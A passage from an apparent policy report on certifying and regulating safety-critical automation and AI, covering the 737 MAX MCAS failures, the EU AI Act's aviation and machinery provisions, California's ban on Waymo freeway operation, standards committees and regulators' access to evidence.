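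The US House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes how the mistake got through certification. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no sign that any of them had told the FAA. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA staff who agreed did not know that it now worked at low speeds. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who replied reported potential undue pressure. An international panel of regulators found that Boeing had not kept its certification documents up to date as MCAS changed.

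On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots kept bringing it back up until they lost control. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft by switching off the stabiliser's motor.

The FAA told airlines to make sure that pilots knew this procedure. That December, it estimated that without a software fix, about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The pilots had switched off the motor, but at high speed they could not turn the stabiliser by hand, and MCAS activated again after they switched the motor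 back on. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after most other authorities had done so.

### What Congress changed

After the two crashes, which killed 346 people, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Its main changes to certification were:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and about later changes to it.
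- The FAA may not delegate findings about a new safety-critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond.
- The FAA must approve each member of a manufacturer's delegated unit, and it can fine managers who put pressure on them.
- Large manufacturers need a safety management system, and their employees have stronger protection if they report a problem.

The first two changes directly address the mistakes in the MCAS assessment. The other two depend more on how Boeing and the FAA behave. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made interference less likely, but that its managers could still retaliate against unit members, for example through their pay. Congress kept delegation, probably because the FAA could not certify airliners without it. The same system had also approved many aircraft with excellent safety records.

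The corrected MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. Engineers could make these changes without retraining anything, and regulators could check each one against a requirement. This is an advantage of white-box components, but it helped only after the crashes. Before them, the clear link from code to requirement did not reveal that the hazard assessment behind the requirement was wrong.

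The case also matters for runtime assurance, because a simple, fully verified monitor that can override a neural network could do similar harm if it relied on one faulty sensor.

### Courts and prosecutors

A court considers the evidence only after an accident, but it can force a company to hand over documents that no regulator has seen. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. Most of the money went to airlines. A jury acquitted the only Boeing employee to stand trial, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed the charge against the company at the Justice Department's request. Boeing accepted liability to the families of people killed on the Ethiopian flight, so their civil cases were mainly about the amount of compensation.

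After Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the car's operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. In August 2025, by contrast, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third to blame for a fatal crash in which a driver using its Autopilot system had looked away from the road, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million.

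Verdicts like this give companies a strong financial reason to collect good evidence. They are less useful as guidance for engineers, since a jury does not have to state what evidence would have been enough, and many companies settle before trial.

### How EU law divides the decision

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law requires a third party to assess, or is itself such a product.

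The AI Act's requirements will apply directly to products such as lifts and medical devices. For aircraft, cars and trains, EU lawmakers left the decision with the authorities that already regulate them. Article 108 of the Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, extends this duty to more parts of aviation law without changing who certifies aircraft. EASA therefore still decides whether the evidence for a traffic detector is enough, and the detector's maker does not need a separate approval under the AI Act.

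The same amendment moved machinery into this second group. The Commission must now write matching AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). According to EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, a manufacturer should then need one assessment for a machine and its AI component instead of two. EUROGIP adds that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

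These are the main dates, as the law stands in December 2026:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Article 108 for aviation, as amended, and similar articles for cars and trains |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest of the AI Act, but not the high-risk requirements |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for listed uses, such as safety components in road-traffic control |
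| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products, and the deadline for matching machinery requirements |

The AI Act's high-risk requirements do not yet apply to any product. When they do, a design already on the market can stay there without meeting them until the manufacturer changes it significantly. The amendment does not define how much retraining would count as a significant change.

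For most machinery, the manufacturer assesses its own product. The Machinery Regulation makes third-party assessment compulsory for six categories, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Most are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts, but one consists of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The neural network that stops a circular saw when it detects a hand on camera could belong to this category. It is unclear whether a network still counts as self-evolving once its developers have frozen it. If it does not, the manufacturer might be able to assess it without a third party, even though freezing a network does not make it easier to inspect.

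In September 2025, industry groups asked for a delay to these provisions in a *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), partly because they feared that assessors would interpret them differently. The July 2026 amendment contains no such delay. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) replied that notified bodies can qualify to assess AI machinery before standards are agreed, by showing that their staff are competent and demonstrating their procedures on test models. This does not fully answer the industry's concern, because two competent bodies could still disagree about whether a hand detector is good enough.

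The manufacturer also has some influence over whether the high-risk rules apply. Under the amended AI Act, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the manufacturer states that purpose. But a component whose failure would endanger people also counts as a safety component, so a carmaker could not avoid the definition by calling its pedestrian detector a comfort feature. As with MCAS, the manufacturer classifies the component first, and someone else has to catch any error.

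### Why California barred Waymo from freeways

California combines approval in advance with close supervision afterwards. Under rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. It must complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and prepare a safety case. The department adopted the rules in April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* records three rounds of public comments, the last two on revised drafts.

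Meeting the mileage requirement proves little by itself. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the rate is below 60 per million miles, about nine times the human rate in San Francisco. The safety case has to supply most of the evidence, and the DMV can restrict a permit if later events contradict it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver and only six had permits to test without one.

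On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones where people were working, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Similar incidents had occurred on 18 May. Waymo stopped its freeway service that month, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases in which its cars had entered closed work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Some had driven past signs closing the ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo later resumed the service.

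On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

The DMV based its decision on a specific failure that recurred after Waymo tried to correct it. It did not dispute Waymo's favourable crash record. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department still considered the cars a hazard despite corrective actions and earlier restrictions.

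That was a reasonable use of the evidence. Waymo's main crash comparison leaves out freeways, so it provides little evidence of how the cars drive there. The lack of collisions in work zones is also weak evidence. Even if 20 cars had entered work zones without hitting anything, the chance of a collision per entry could be as high as 15 per cent. Waymo had also failed to correct a known fault, which weakens its pooled crash record as evidence for the next software release. Still, an order based on a few incidents could do harm if it moved passengers from safer driverless cars to human drivers. The DMV limited that risk by not restricting Waymo's service on ordinary streets.

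Waymo then paused its driverless freeway service in other states. On 20 November, it announced two more federal recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where people direct traffic by hand (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). The California restriction will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work. The DMV has not published a pass mark, such as a number of work zones that the cars must handle correctly.

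### Who sits on the standards committees

Regulators rarely write the technical details of standards themselves. They usually rely on committees of engineers, most of whom work for companies that will have to follow the standards. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee on machine learning includes manufacturers, suppliers, researchers, and FAA and EASA staff. SAE's members take part as individual experts, but their employers generally pay for their time and travel.

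The voting rules limit what any one company can do:

- At ISO, each country has one vote. Consensus means that no important group still firmly opposes the text on a substantial issue, so it does not require everyone to agree.
- ASTM needs 90 per cent approval from the main committee and must consider every negative vote. Producers may not have more votes than all other members combined.
- Under the US rules for safety standards such as UL 4600, no single interest group should hold more than a third of the seats.
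- In the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, only national standards organisations vote on standards that the EU has requested. ETUC can take part on behalf of workers, but it has no vote.

Critics argue that industry is setting its own test. A company can afford to send several engineers to meetings for years, while a union or a victims' group may not be able to send one. Large companies may also favour requirements they already meet and that newer competitors would find expensive. This can happen without anyone acting dishonestly, since engineers naturally recommend the methods they know.

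The usual argument for having industry members on a standards committee is that few people outside industry have built a certified flight computer or trained a pedestrian detector, so a committee without industry members would probably write requirements that nobody could meet or that missed the real problems. The aviation committee's draft also excludes the two strictest assurance levels, which shows some restraint. This is only modest evidence of independence, since few of the committee's members are likely to have a learned component ready for those levels.

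Both arguments have some merit, and they concern different decisions. Industry engineers are well placed to judge whether a test can detect a fault. They have no special authority to decide how many deaths the public should accept, and they have a financial interest in the answer. Governments can still make that second decision themselves when they use a committee's standard. The FAA, for example, accepts DO-178C as one way to show compliance, but it does not have to accept the new machine-learning standard.

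Governments still depend on the committees' timetable. If a company follows a *harmonised standard* that the EU has listed, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk AI. EU lawmakers then postponed the high-risk rules, partly because of the delays. The first of the standards, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the rest were still in development.

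### What regulators can see and understand

An authority can confidently refuse approval only if it understands the evidence and can check it. For the pedestrian detector, a carmaker might report that the network found 99.9 per cent of the people in its test images. If the authority also gets the images, it can look for missing conditions and wrong labels. If it can run the network, it can try images the developer has never seen. But the authority would need thousands of its own images and people who know how to choose them, and the carmaker would have to share a network it probably regards as a trade secret.

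EASA raised these issues with Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. Its suggested questions included what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence an authority needs, what it can review directly, and what may need independent assessment. EASA recommended early, non-binding talks with developers and a group within each authority that combines certification, data, cybersecurity, legal and human-factors skills. It did not say how many specialists the group would need, and a small authority may have trouble hiring even a few.

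The National Academies also want regulators to become more competent in machine learning, so that they can act as a "smart customer" for the evidence. Training would help, but the Boeing case suggests that staff numbers and access to information also matter. The FAA had engineers who could understand a single-sensor design, but some of them did not know how much MCAS had changed.

Companies can also withhold information after an accident. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had at first shown it only the video up to the initial stop. Cruise disputed this, but later admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors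 that a report it sent to NHTSA had left out the dragging.

California's 2026 rules require companies to report more than crashes, including system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. These reports could reveal a problem earlier, although they still come from the company. The National Academies propose that a publicly funded, independent body receive reports of crashes and near misses, analyse them and publish the results. Technical experts would regularly change the test scenarios to include recent failures, which would make it harder for developers to train a system to pass. The National Transportation Safety Board already does part of this work, but it investigates few road crashes and can recommend changes but not order them.
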